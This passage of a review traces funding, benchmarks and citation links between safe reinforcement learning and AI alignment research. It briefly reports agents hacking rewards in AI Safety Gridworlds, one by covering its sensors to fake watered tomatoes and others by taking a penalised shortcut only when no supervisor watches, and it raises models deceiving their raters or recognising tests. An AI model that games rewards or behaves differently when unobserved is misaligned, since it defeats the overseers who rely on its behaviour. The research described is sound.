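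| Achiam and colleagues | 2017 | NSF (TRUST, CCF-0424422) | Berkeley Deep Drive; Siemens |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | 2017 | Swiss National Science Foundation (200020_159557); NSERC (RGPIN-2014-04634); Ontario Early Researcher Award | Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems |
| Fisac and colleagues | 2017 | NSF Cyber-Physical Systems (ActionWebs, 0931843; FORCES, 1239166); NSF Bridge to Doctorate; Navy and Air Force MURIs; EU (COGENT, 301436) | "la Caixa" Foundation |
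| Alshiekh and colleagues | 2017 | Air Force Research Laboratory; DARPA (W911NF-16-1-0001); Army Research Office; NSF (1617639); Austrian Science Fund (RiSE, S11406-N23); German Excellence Initiative | None named |
| Chow and colleagues | 2018 | None named | Google employed the authors |
| Brunke and colleagues | 2021 | NSERC; Canada Research Chairs; CIFAR AI Chair | None named |
| Gu and colleagues | 2022 | EU Horizon 2020 (Human Brain Project, 945539) | None named |
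| *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* | 2022 | National Natural Science Foundation of China; science ministry's 2030 Innovation Megaprojects | Tsinghua–Toyota centre; Horizon Robotics |
| *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* | 2022 | National Key R&D Program of China (2022YFB4701400); National Natural Science Foundation of China (U21B6002) | None named |
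| *From Text to Trajectory* | 2024 | National Natural Science Foundation of China (62225202, 62202029) | Young Elite Scientists Sponsorship Program |

Acknowledgements rarely include the amount each funder gave. A small gift from a company and a five-year government award can appear in the same sentence.

### Public money in alignment papers

DARPA helped pay for one of the best-known early alignment papers, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. The paper studies a robot that tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing in advance what that reward is, and suggests building machines that arrive at the right purpose over time. The DARPA money came from SIMPLEX, a program on scientific discovery. Hadfield-Menell also had an NSF graduate fellowship.

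The same four researchers wrote *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), about when a robot has reason to let a person switch it off. NSF supported this work through a CAREER award, which goes to early-career faculty, and through Hadfield-Menell's fellowship. A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), grew out of a workshop in a series sponsored by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment non-profit, and had partial support from the Australian Research Council.

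Of the four papers, only Amodei and colleagues' *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) acknowledges no public agency. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, supported Paul Christiano's work on it. Christiano did a minority of that work as a contractor for Theiss Research and at OpenAI. The authors also thank the Google Brain team.

| Alignment paper | Year | Public funder and program | Other support |
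|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | 2016 | DARPA (SIMPLEX; Defense Sciences Office, N66001-15-2-4048); NSF Graduate Research Fellowship | Center for Human-Compatible AI; Future of Life Institute; Berkeley Deep Drive |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | 2016 | None named | Future of Life Institute (2015-143898); Google Brain |
| *The Off-Switch Game* | 2016 | NSF (CAREER, 1652083; fellowship, DGE-1106400) | Center for Human-Compatible AI; Open Philanthropy; Future of Life Institute; Berkeley Deep Drive |
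| *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* | 2017 | Australian Research Council (DP150104590) | Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop |

At Berkeley the two fields shared researchers as well as funders. Abbeel co-wrote both papers with Hadfield-Menell, the Mars rover paper and Constrained Policy Optimization, and Berkeley Deep Drive supported three of these four. A researcher there could evidently work on stated limits and on unstated goals within about a year, with partly the same funders. Public agencies did fund alignment, so a refusal to pay for it does not explain the separation between the communities. But the public money came through a program on another subject, awards to individuals and a general research grant. Nobody had to answer a public call for alignment research, and no such call brought these researchers together the way NSF's meetings brought together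 control engineers and computer scientists.

### Did the grants lead or follow?

A paper's funding acknowledgement doesn't show whether the agency prompted the research. A call for proposals can draw researchers into a subject they would otherwise have ignored, but researchers can also choose a subject themselves and then find an agency willing to fund it, or persuade one to issue a call.

The Achiam, Berkenkamp and Fisac papers came out in May 2017, three months before DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, and the shielding paper came out in the same month as the announcement. The program therefore cannot have prompted these four papers. DARPA was asking for more of something that academics already knew how to do on a small scale. The program may well have prompted later papers, but this sample is not enough to tell, because every safe-RL paper in it from after 2017 comes from Google or from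 researchers outside the US.

NSF's program is a harder case, since it began in 2008. Claire Tomlin, the last author of the drone paper, had published on reachability with John Lygeros and Shankar Sastry in 1999, so the program did not create the method. Gillula and Tomlin published a way to learn safely during operation in 2011, two years after the first competition, and the 2017 paper grew out of this work. The timing fits equally well whether NSF's money drew control engineers towards learning or they noticed how well machine learning was doing and used the money they had.

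In 2016, eight years into the program, Amodei and colleagues wrote that the cyber-physical systems community had not focused much on modern machine learning, where formal verification is often not feasible. This is some evidence that the program did not strongly influence what researchers studied. However, NSF's first call had not made learning a theme, so the community's slow move toward it shows little about whether researchers take up the topics a call does include.

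The people who shape a call for proposals may come from the field. Michael Branicky, who helped present NSF's new program in 2008, was a control researcher whose work Perkins and Barto had cited in 2002. DARPA's managers serve short terms, so the agency constantly needs new ones who know the subject, and NSF relies on reviewers from the field. As a result, calls often describe what leading researchers already want to do. They still matter, because they can turn a small group's interest into a subject that many universities hire for and train students in.

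Much of the money also supported individual researchers more than specific topics. Fellowships, research chairs and early-career awards appear in at least half of the sixteen acknowledgements, and their holders usually have considerable freedom in what they study. Hadfield-Menell's NSF fellowship, for example, supported alignment research years before NSF had a program on anything similar.

The spread of funders across countries also makes it unlikely that safe RL owes its methods to the wording of one agency's calls. Researchers in Switzerland, Canada, Austria and China worked on Lyapunov functions, reachability and shields with money from agencies that had no part in the American calls. They shared a training in control theory or formal methods and a growing interest in RL. The foreign work is not a fully independent comparison, because ideas and people did cross borders, as Zeilinger's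 EU grant and the three-country shielding paper show.

The grants more plausibly affected scale and emphasis: how many people could work on these methods, for how long, and on which machines. Measuring that effect would require comparing researchers who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, to see whether their research topics later diverged. NSF publishes its awards but not the proposals it declines, so outsiders have data on only one of the two groups.

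## How the alignment community took up safe exploration

### Private money for alignment

Private donors began to fund alignment research on a noticeable scale in 2015. The Future of Life Institute held a research competition that year and awarded about $7 million, most of it from Elon Musk, to 37 projects. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, contributed to the competition and later helped start Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. In 2017 it awarded OpenAI a grant of $30 million over three years.

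AI companies supported the work by paying researchers salaries and letting them use company computers, so the researchers' papers often acknowledge no grant. Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety research, which makes their spending hard to compare with the budgets of NSF or DARPA.

The Future of Life Institute helped pay for the paper that put safe exploration on the alignment community's list of problems, and DeepMind and OpenAI employed the people who built the first tests for it.

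### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It argues that researchers can discuss accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence, and it uses the example of a robot that cleans an office.

Two of the five problems arise when designers give the robot the wrong objective. It may knock over a vase because that makes cleaning faster (a negative side effect), or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). The third, scalable oversight, arises when people know what they want but can't practically check the robot's work often enough. The last two can occur even if the objective is correct. A robot trained in offices may use dangerous methods on a factory floor (distributional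 shift), or it may put a wet mop into an electrical outlet while learning to mop (a failure of safe exploration).

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of its five problems and refers readers to García and Fernández's survey. It also raises the question of whether existing solutions would still work for more capable systems. Engineers who know that a robot helicopter might crash can program it to gain height whenever it comes too close to the ground, but they could hardly list everything that might go wrong when a learning system runs a power grid.

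Several of the paper's proposals would have been familiar to control engineers. A drone far above the ground can explore freely because there is time to rescue it, which is the idea behind a safe set. A trusted policy can also limit the learner to actions from which recovery is possible, much as a safety filter does. The paper also proposed practising in simulation, learning from human demonstrations, using objectives that give more weight to rare catastrophes, and having a person check risky actions. It noted that a learner may explore too much, or too quickly, for a person to keep up.

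It also called for a set of toy environments with many kinds of trap, both physical and abstract, so that an algorithm could not do well by learning to avoid just one. DeepMind released such a set the following year.

### DeepMind's island

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) illustrated eight safety problems using worlds on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. In each world, the learning system receives a reward, and a hidden score measures what the designers actually want. The paper classed problems where the reward and the score differ as specification problems, and those where they are the same, including safe exploration, as robustness problems.

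*AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a test of safe exploration in which a robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island. The robot earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, and the episode ends if it enters the water. It also receives its distance from the nearest water, which it is supposed to keep above zero at all times, including while it learns.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard RL algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. Both learned to reach the goal, but they stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. Neither algorithm could handle a constraint, so both ignored the distance reading. The result shows that ordinary RL explores unsafely, but not how safe-RL methods would perform. Leike and colleagues mentioned Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) as a possible remedy but did not test it.

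The algorithms also failed the specification tests. In one world, the system earned reward for tomatoes that looked watered, and it learned to stand in a cell that put a bucket over its head, which made every tomato look watered. In another, a shortcut carried a 30-point penalty only when a supervisor was present, and both algorithms took it whenever the supervisor was absent.

Leike and colleagues argued that specification problems should probably have higher priority than robustness problems. A system that seeks reward has an incentive to become more robust, because failures reduce its reward, but it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward. This argument is good for systems that have finished training but weaker for safe exploration. The robot on the island learned to avoid water by falling into it, and safe exploration is supposed to prevent the loss of a hundred robots during that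 learning.

Some current models still have difficulty with these worlds. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on them. In the supervisor world, versions that could not learn from earlier attempts had a hidden score of 17, which is what a three-step shortcut would earn after the 30-point penalty. Both models reached 41 when they could reflect on simple danger warnings from earlier attempts.

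### OpenAI's Safety Gym

Leike and colleagues had suggested three-dimensional worlds with realistic physics as a next step. OpenAI released a set of these, called Safety Gym, in November 2019. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei pointed out that only one of DeepMind's worlds measured safe exploration. They proposed constrained RL as the standard way to define the problem, and designed Safety Gym to compare constrained RL algorithms.

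Safety Gym has 18 main tests, which combine three simulated robots (a simple point, a car and the four-legged "Doggo"), three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box) and two levels of difficulty. The robots must avoid dangers such as fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes in every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorising a route.

The baseline experiments set a limit of 25 steps with unsafe interactions per 1,000-step episode, on average. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps, so a robot that stayed exactly at the limit throughout would have done something unsafe in 250,000 of them. DeepMind's island environment allowed no violations.

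The table shows average results over the 18 tests, relative to PPO. PPO and TRPO ignore cost, and the other three algorithms are designed to limit it.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

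The Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit by the end of training but gave up most of the reward. They did especially badly with Doggo, where PPO-Lagrangian earned essentially no reward, although ordinary PPO learned to walk without trouble. They still incurred about a quarter of PPO's cost over all of training. Ray and colleagues explained that standard algorithms of this type "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them."

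CPO's poor result contradicted Achiam's own 2017 paper, where CPO kept closer to the limit than a Lagrangian method did. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors, which probably mattered more in these harder environments. They also left out the learned predictor of failures that the 2017 version used as a safety margin, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to CPO.

OpenAI's announcement post, *Safety Gym* (2019), suggested that developers would eventually measure the safety of AI systems as routinely as their performance, and that governments could use these measurements to set standards. It also advertised jobs in safe exploration.

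### From Berkeley to OpenAI

Joshua Achiam connects the two communities more directly than any grant does. Achiam developed CPO as a doctoral student at Berkeley, partly with NSF money, and then worked on OpenAI's Safe Exploration team. Achiam's advisers were Pieter Abbeel, who had co-written papers in both fields, and Shankar Sastry, who had worked on reachability in the 1990s. In the resulting thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Achiam thanks Jaime Fisac and Dylan Hadfield-Menell at Berkeley as well as Paul Christiano and Jan Leike at OpenAI.

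This career probably helps explain why a company concerned with alignment built its benchmark around constrained Markov decision processes. Achiam and Adam Stooke, a colleague on the team, then worked on a version of the Lagrangian method that borrows the PID controller from control engineering. It adjusts the penalty according to the current violation, past violations and how quickly the cost is changing, which reduces the swings.

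At the end of the thesis, Achiam argues that AI safety researchers neglect established engineering practice and risk "reinventing the wheel". Nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers distinguish a loss (harm that has occurred) from a hazard (a condition likely to lead to harm). They analyse hazards throughout a system's life and treat safety as a property of the whole system. In Achiam's experience, most AI safety researchers did not know these concepts, and some thought older methods of specification were irrelevant because AI behaviour is hard to specify.

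Achiam also acknowledged the limits of Safety Gym, whose hazards are crude versions of those in robotics. Even the best constrained RL algorithm could not make a chatbot's medical advice reliable unless someone had first assembled correct medical data and ways to test the answers. According to a footnote, the language model GPT-3 helped write the thesis's final paragraph.

### Attention moves to language models

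Safe exploration had never been a large part of AI safety research. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) counted papers up to 2019 and found that it was a low-volume but growing topic. Interpretability contributed most to the field's growth. The counts come from keyword searches that picked up many papers in applied computing journals, so they are only a rough guide to what alignment researchers were doing.

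Some researchers concerned with the largest risks had other priorities by then. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined 29 research directions that might help prevent human extinction. They devoted entries to transparency, preference learning and ways to shut a system down, but none specifically to safe exploration. They thought that work on present dangers, such as those from self-driving cars, could help if the solutions also worked for much more powerful systems, but that solutions that didn't could create a false sense of security.

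The success of chatbots then changed what exploration meant in practice. A chatbot trained with RLHF explores by writing unusual answers, which a person or a reward model scores. A bad answer during training rarely harms anyone. The more pressing questions were whether the scores reflected what people wanted and whether a model might deceive the people scoring it. Ray and colleagues had expected safe exploration to become urgent as developers moved RL from simulators into the real world, but the most influential systems of the next few years learned mainly from text.

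Academic safe-RL researchers kept using the OpenAI benchmark and its successor, Safety Gymnasium. In December 2025, *SB-TRPO* still compared its algorithm with CPO and both Lagrangian methods from 2019. It set the permitted cost to zero instead of 25, which is closer to what DeepMind's island environment required. Meanwhile, much of AI safety research had moved to attacks on language models and defences against them.

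### Reasons for ranking it low

One argument against working on safe exploration is that companies will do it anyway. A manufacturer loses money whenever a robot destroys itself or injures a customer, so it has a reason to pay for safer training. Alignment Newsletter's *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety* summarises a related view from Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind, who did not see safety and capability as very distinct, because a good AI system also has to be safe and reliable.

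*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, used similar reasoning to look for neglected topics. IAPS reviewed 61 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and considered whether each type of research would protect a company's reputation, ease its regulatory burden or make its products more useful. It found three areas with few or no papers where companies' incentives were unlikely to strengthen, including "safety by design" and the safety of several AI systems that interact. IAPS concluded that these areas might progress slowly without outside support.

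Incentives are a weaker safeguard when the harm falls on other people or is too rare to appear in tests. A company that trains a warehouse robot will soon notice broken shelves, but it may not notice a one-in-a-million accident until the robot is in use.

The other main argument is that constrained RL takes the cost as given, so it merely moves the alignment problem from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues pointed out that a system can learn a cost from human data. They also conjectured that costs would transfer better between tasks than rewards would. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, but a rule against hitting people applies to both.

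This reply is convincing for simple physical harms, which are similar across many tasks, but less so for harms that depend on what a particular person wants. Ray and colleagues did not test the conjecture in their experiments.

### Agents on real computers

Language models can now take actions as well as write answers. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an agent can take harmful actions directly, while a chatbot can cause harm only through what its user does with the answer. An agent that explores by trying an unfamiliar command may delete somebody's files.

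*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training with RL, tells developers never to train a web agent on a live website, because an exploring agent could press a real delete button ten thousand times overnight. It recommends training on a copy of the site or a simulated one, and requiring a person to confirm risky actions once the agent is in use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had proposed essentially the same measures, simulated exploration and human oversight, ten years earlier.

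Training an agent in a copy of a website protects the real one, but the agent may still learn dangerous habits. *TAP* (2026) studied tasks in which an unsafe shortcut, such as deleting something without inspecting it, usually works but occasionally does severe damage. Agents built on three open models became less safe after ordinary RL with GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models.

GRPO has a model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose that deleting a folder without looking inside saves time but causes a disaster once in a thousand attempts. If all 16 attempts in a group took this shortcut, there would still be about a 98% chance of no disaster, so training would seldom show the agent why the shortcut is dangerous. Penalizing disasters more heavily makes no difference in a group without one. In *TAP*'s experiments,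 a larger penalty worked less well than the paper's own method, which emphasizes rare bad outcomes and made all three agents safer than they were before training.

Other training may do less damage to safety. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* reports that agents trained first for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84% of their safety gains. Training agents to be more useful therefore need not make them reckless, but tasks that reward risky shortcuts are a harder case.

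Recent work on agents often discusses these problems under other names. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) connects unwanted actions by language-model agents to earlier RL research on side effects and reversibility. One earlier method penalises a system for making states unreachable, and another learns which actions are irreversible from the order in which events normally occur. Such methods could provide a cost function without anyone listing every possible harm. Ray and colleagues objected in 2019 that a ban on irreversible actions also rules out good ones. For example, an agent cannot take back an email, even if the user wanted it sent.

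## Where the two communities publish and whom they cite

Researchers who train robots and those who train language-model agents now face some of the same problems, such as how to stop a learning system from doing irreversible damage. They can build on each other's answers only if they come across them, which depends on where each group publishes and what it reads. Several studies have mapped research on AI safety, but they define the field differently, and none set out to measure the gap between safe RL and alignment.

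### Conferences, journals and forums

Control engineers present their work at the Conference on Decision and Control (CDC) and the American Control Conference (ACC), and publish in journals such as Automatica. Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control (HSCC) is a conference on machines whose continuous motion depends on discrete software, and Learning for Dynamics and Control (L4DC) covers machine learning in control. Robotics researchers meet at conferences such as the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA).

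The reference list in the safe-RL review by Gu and colleagues gives an idea of how much the field relies on each kind of venue. The list is alphabetical, and 42 of its first 213 entries come from control or robotics venues. These include seven from ICRA, four from CDC, three from Automatica, two from ACC, and one each from L4DC and HSCC. Another 41 come from four large machine learning and AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI). Gu and colleagues cite 34 more as preprints on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without peer review. Most of the rest are books or articles from other fields and smaller AI venues, and none of the 213 is a forum post.

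Safe RL research appears mainly at machine learning conferences and in control venues, and alignment researchers use the former. Constrained Policy Optimization appeared at ICML, and the Lyapunov paper by Chow and colleagues appeared at NeurIPS, where Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had presented Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning in 2016. Someone who follows these conferences for alignment papers will probably come across constrained RL too, but is more likely to miss work on safety filters. Ames and colleagues presented their overview of control barrier functions at the European Control Conference, and Fisac and colleagues published their work on a learning drone in a journal on automatic control.

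Alignment researchers also publish a great deal outside conferences and journals. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, collected 707 alignment papers from arXiv and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated online forum where posts can be much shorter than papers. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. *Unintentional AI safety research*, a post on the related forum LessWrong, cites a 2022 survey in which about half of respondents called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research.

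Juric and colleagues had already noted in 2020 that much interesting AI safety research appeared only as preprints, or on blogs and in the comments below them, which makes it harder to share ideas and easier to reinvent them. Some work is never published at all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, had decided for security reasons not to publish most of its research.

### What counts as evidence

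The venues also differ in the evidence their authors usually offer. The table describes common practice, and there are many exceptions.

| Venue | Usual evidence | What readers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Control and robotics conferences and journals | A proof about a mathematical model, often with a simulation or a test on a real machine | Whether the proof is correct and its assumptions fit the machine |
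| Machine-learning conferences | Comparisons with other algorithms on shared benchmarks, sometimes with theorems | Whether the results hold when others run the code |
| Preprints and company reports | Experiments, proofs or arguments, as the authors choose | Whatever the authors or the company release |
| Alignment Forum | Conceptual arguments, early results and summaries of longer papers | The reasoning, and the authors' replies to comments |

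*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and finds that work on safe RL concentrates on mathematically well-defined problems such as stability, convergence and constraint satisfaction. Most of these papers test their methods in simulation, and research on real robots and other physical systems is fairly limited. About 10% of all 383 papers present algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments, while tested algorithms frequently lack such proofs.

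Alignment researchers agree less on what would settle a question. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that they can't simply adopt the standards of mainstream AI, which rewards high average scores on benchmarks. An alignment researcher has to show that a system will *not* do something, even in rare cases or when someone tries to make it. If a model behaves well in 99.9% of tests, its behavior in the remaining 0.1% matters most.

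Control engineers will find parts of this argument familiar. Reachability analysis also looks for the worst case, and Navaie takes the idea of stricter evidence for worse harms from aviation, where engineers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. But Navaie thinks a similar number would make little sense for alignment, because nobody has data on how often alignment failures occur or a clear list of what they are. An advanced model might also behave well because it recognises the test, which would make a good result harder to interpret than one from a test of car brakes.

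Navaie also examined ten alignment papers: four on RLHF, three on safety testing, two on interpretability and one on robustness. The table shows how many met each of five standards. The last column gives the range that probably contains the true share if the ten papers are representative.

| Standard | Papers that met it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
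| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Cites independent verification of its main claim | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Discusses remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in alignment research. This may be true, but the standard is hard for any new paper to meet, since other researchers rarely repeat an experiment before publication. An outside audit before publication is possible but takes much more organisation. Navaie coded the papers alone and did not apply the same test to control or mainstream machine-learning papers, so the results do not show that alignment papers do worse. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and a second coder, is under way.

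Full disclosure in company reports might reveal trade secrets or help someone misuse a model. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure so that outsiders can still check a safety claim when a company can't publish all the evidence for it.

Forum posts also get a kind of review, but it happens in public after publication, and readers can ask for more analysis but cannot require it as a journal editor can. When Kirchner and colleagues posted a summary of their study, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, one reader asked whether grouping the papers on a two-dimensional map had lost information. The researchers replied that they had used all 768 dimensions of their data. Another reader asked whether adding papers missing from the first collection would change the groups. They answered that the old groups still looked distinct with the new papers added,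 but conceded that rerunning the grouping might give slightly different ones.

### A map with no safe-RL cluster

Citations give a more direct picture of who builds on whose work. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, has a map of science that groups papers into clusters according to their citation links. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used it to look for work on robustness (reliability under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability and reward learning (ways for a system to learn its objective from people). They proceeded in four steps:

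1. They took keywords from three documents about AI safety and the papers these cited. "Safe exploration" was one of the keywords for robustness.
2. They listed every cluster in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were AI papers. This gave 42 clusters.
3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept the 13 clusters that seemed to focus on a safety topic.
4. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13, and dropped clusters in which fewer than 40% of papers seemed relevant.

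Eight clusters with 15,197 papers remained.

| Area | Subjects of the clusters | Clusters | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Inputs designed to fool a model; poisoned training data; testing and verification | 3 | 6,154 |
| Interpretability | Explaining neural networks; extracting decision rules from them | 2 | 5,004 |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from demonstrations, feedback or other contact with people | 3 | 4,039 |

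None of the eight clusters is about safe RL, nor is any of the other five on the shortlist. The closest is a cluster of 781 papers on testing and verifying machine-learning systems.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which had put safe exploration on the alignment community's list, was in a ninth cluster that Toner and Acharya describe separately. The cluster contains 1,268 papers and books on AI risks and the future of AI, about 41% of which seemed relevant to AI safety. The most cited is Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, followed by *Concrete Problems*, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*. *Concrete Problems* discusses a cleaning robot, but its grouping with books on machines that surpass people suggests that many of the researchers who cited it were interested in the long-term future of AI. Robotics researchers may also have read it, since a widely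 cited work can have many readers outside its own cluster.

### Could the method have hidden control research?

The missing safe-RL cluster looks like evidence that the field is small or isolated, but Toner and Acharya's method could also explain it.

Their keywords came from a blog post by DeepMind researchers, a list of research topics from Open Philanthropy and a literature review on the safety of artificial general intelligence. All three describe AI safety as alignment researchers see it. The list includes "safe exploration" but not "safe reinforcement learning", "constrained", "reachability" or "barrier function". Of the 213 references Gu and colleagues cite, eight have "safe exploration" in the title, 16 have "safe reinforcement learning" and 29 have "constrained".

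However, a cluster needed a keyword in only 5% of its papers. If all of CSET's keywords count, including "inverse reinforcement learning" and "explainable", 12 of the 213 titles in this reference list (5.6%) match. A similar cluster would therefore narrowly qualify on titles alone, and more easily if the search also covered abstracts. The keywords alone probably did not exclude constrained RL, but they could well have excluded research on safety filters, whose authors have little reason to write "safe exploration" if the filter doesn't learn.

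The rule that half of a cluster must be AI papers is a bigger obstacle for control research. Many papers on reachability or barrier functions involve no machine learning, so a cluster of them could fail the rule even if it included the best work on safe learning. The rule did exclude at least one relevant cluster, the one containing *Concrete Problems*.

Toner and Acharya could also have excluded a safe-RL cluster when they read the titles. They describe the 13 clusters they kept but give only examples of the subjects of the other 29, such as spelling correction and visual navigation. Safe-RL papers may also not have formed a cluster of their own. Toner and Acharya warn that some papers on reward learning might belong to clusters on ordinary deep RL, and the same could easily happen to papers on constrained RL, because they cite the general algorithms they build on. Even a large number of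 safe-RL papers would not appear on this map as a field if they were scattered across many clusters.

The missing cluster is thus weak evidence that the two communities are separate, and the three reward-learning clusters suggest a connection. All three belong to research on human-robot interaction. Their most cited works are a 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations and two early papers on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from behaviour. Pieter Abbeel co-wrote one of the latter and Stuart Russell the other, and both later worked on Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning. So robotics researchers were studying how machines can learn what people want well before alignment took shape as a field. But Toner and Acharya note that much of this work had other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users.

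The estimates are also rough. Toner and Acharya, who call their study exploratory, put the relevant share of one reward-learning cluster at 81% in their main text and 56% in an appendix. The study's clusters predate a major update of the map in August 2021, so they don't cover research since ChatGPT's release.

The size and content of the field depend on how AI safety is defined. The eight clusters made up less than 1% of AI research. In *The state of global AI safety research*, CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) later counted about 30,000 AI safety articles between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of AI research. ETO trained a classifier to recognise research on making AI systems work as intended in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This covers monitoring, control and verification, so it should include much of safe RL. But under ETO's guidelines, an article is less likely to qualify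 if it presents better benchmark scores as key evidence of its value, as many papers on constrained RL do. ETO says that there is no authoritative definition of AI safety research and that its figures are estimates.

### Safe RL in peer-reviewed research

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh easily found papers on safe RL. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI, such as "reinforcement learning", with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers linked to 11 influential works, read the results and kept 383. When they mapped which terms appeared together in titles and abstracts, safe RL formed one of four clusters. The others covered human and social concerns, supervised learning, and attacks on models.

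Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note that the safe-RL cluster closely resembles control theory in its concern with stability, constraints and uncertain environments. They argue that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering, and that people should not equate it with preventing human extinction. Their review supports the claim that a large body of practical safety research exists. It can't show what share of AI safety research this is, because they left out most preprints and the forums where alignment researchers discuss the largest risks. They acknowledge these gaps and urge caution in interpreting the findings.

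Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's map shows which words authors use together, not whom they cite, so it does not establish whether two groups read each other's work. Their review does contain one sign of contact. Early papers on safer training of RL systems mostly addressed technical problems, while more recent ones explicitly try to match a machine's reward to human goals. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh completed their search in November 2023, so they could not follow this trend past that date.

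### Robotics researchers in the alignment literature

Kirchner and colleagues took papers from existing lists of alignment research, added forum posts and used the titles and abstracts to sort everything into five groups: agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. Agent alignment deals with systems that act in an environment, usually after training with RL, and tool alignment with systems such as language models that turn an input into an output.

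The most prolific authors in the agent alignment group include Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, who both work on RL and robotics, so part of the alignment literature comes from the same laboratories as safe RL. In this study, the sharper division is within alignment, between applied work on agents and tools and foundations research, which tries to clarify basic concepts. Foundations research included most of the field's early influential work but had few connections to the applied work. Most foundations research appeared on the Alignment Forum, and a small number of people wrote much of it.

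Kirchner and colleagues' method of collecting papers may understate the size of safe RL. They first included only papers that alignment researchers had listed or that they themselves judged relevant by a deliberately strict standard. They later trained a classifier to find papers they had missed, using alignment papers as positive examples and the papers those cited as negative examples. If alignment researchers had often cited a paper on constrained RL but never listed it as their own, the classifier would have learned to reject papers like it. This method is reasonable for building a clean collection of alignment research, but it removes the papers that would show a link between the fields.

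When Kirchner and colleagues searched arXiv more widely, they found that alignment papers had increased rapidly after 2020. Their first results had shown a decline because the lists they used were mostly from 2020 or earlier. Missing data also explained part of the apparent gap between foundations and agent alignment, since some of the newly added papers fell between the two.

### A measured divide between safety and ethics

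*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, uses much more data but measures the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and a language model to narrow these down to 6,442, and examined who had written papers together. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. Only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other through shared co-authors, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random.

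Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups, which they present as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But the figure was 52.9% with random labels, so most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network rather than from the divide. In many fields, a few people have far more co-authors than everyone else.

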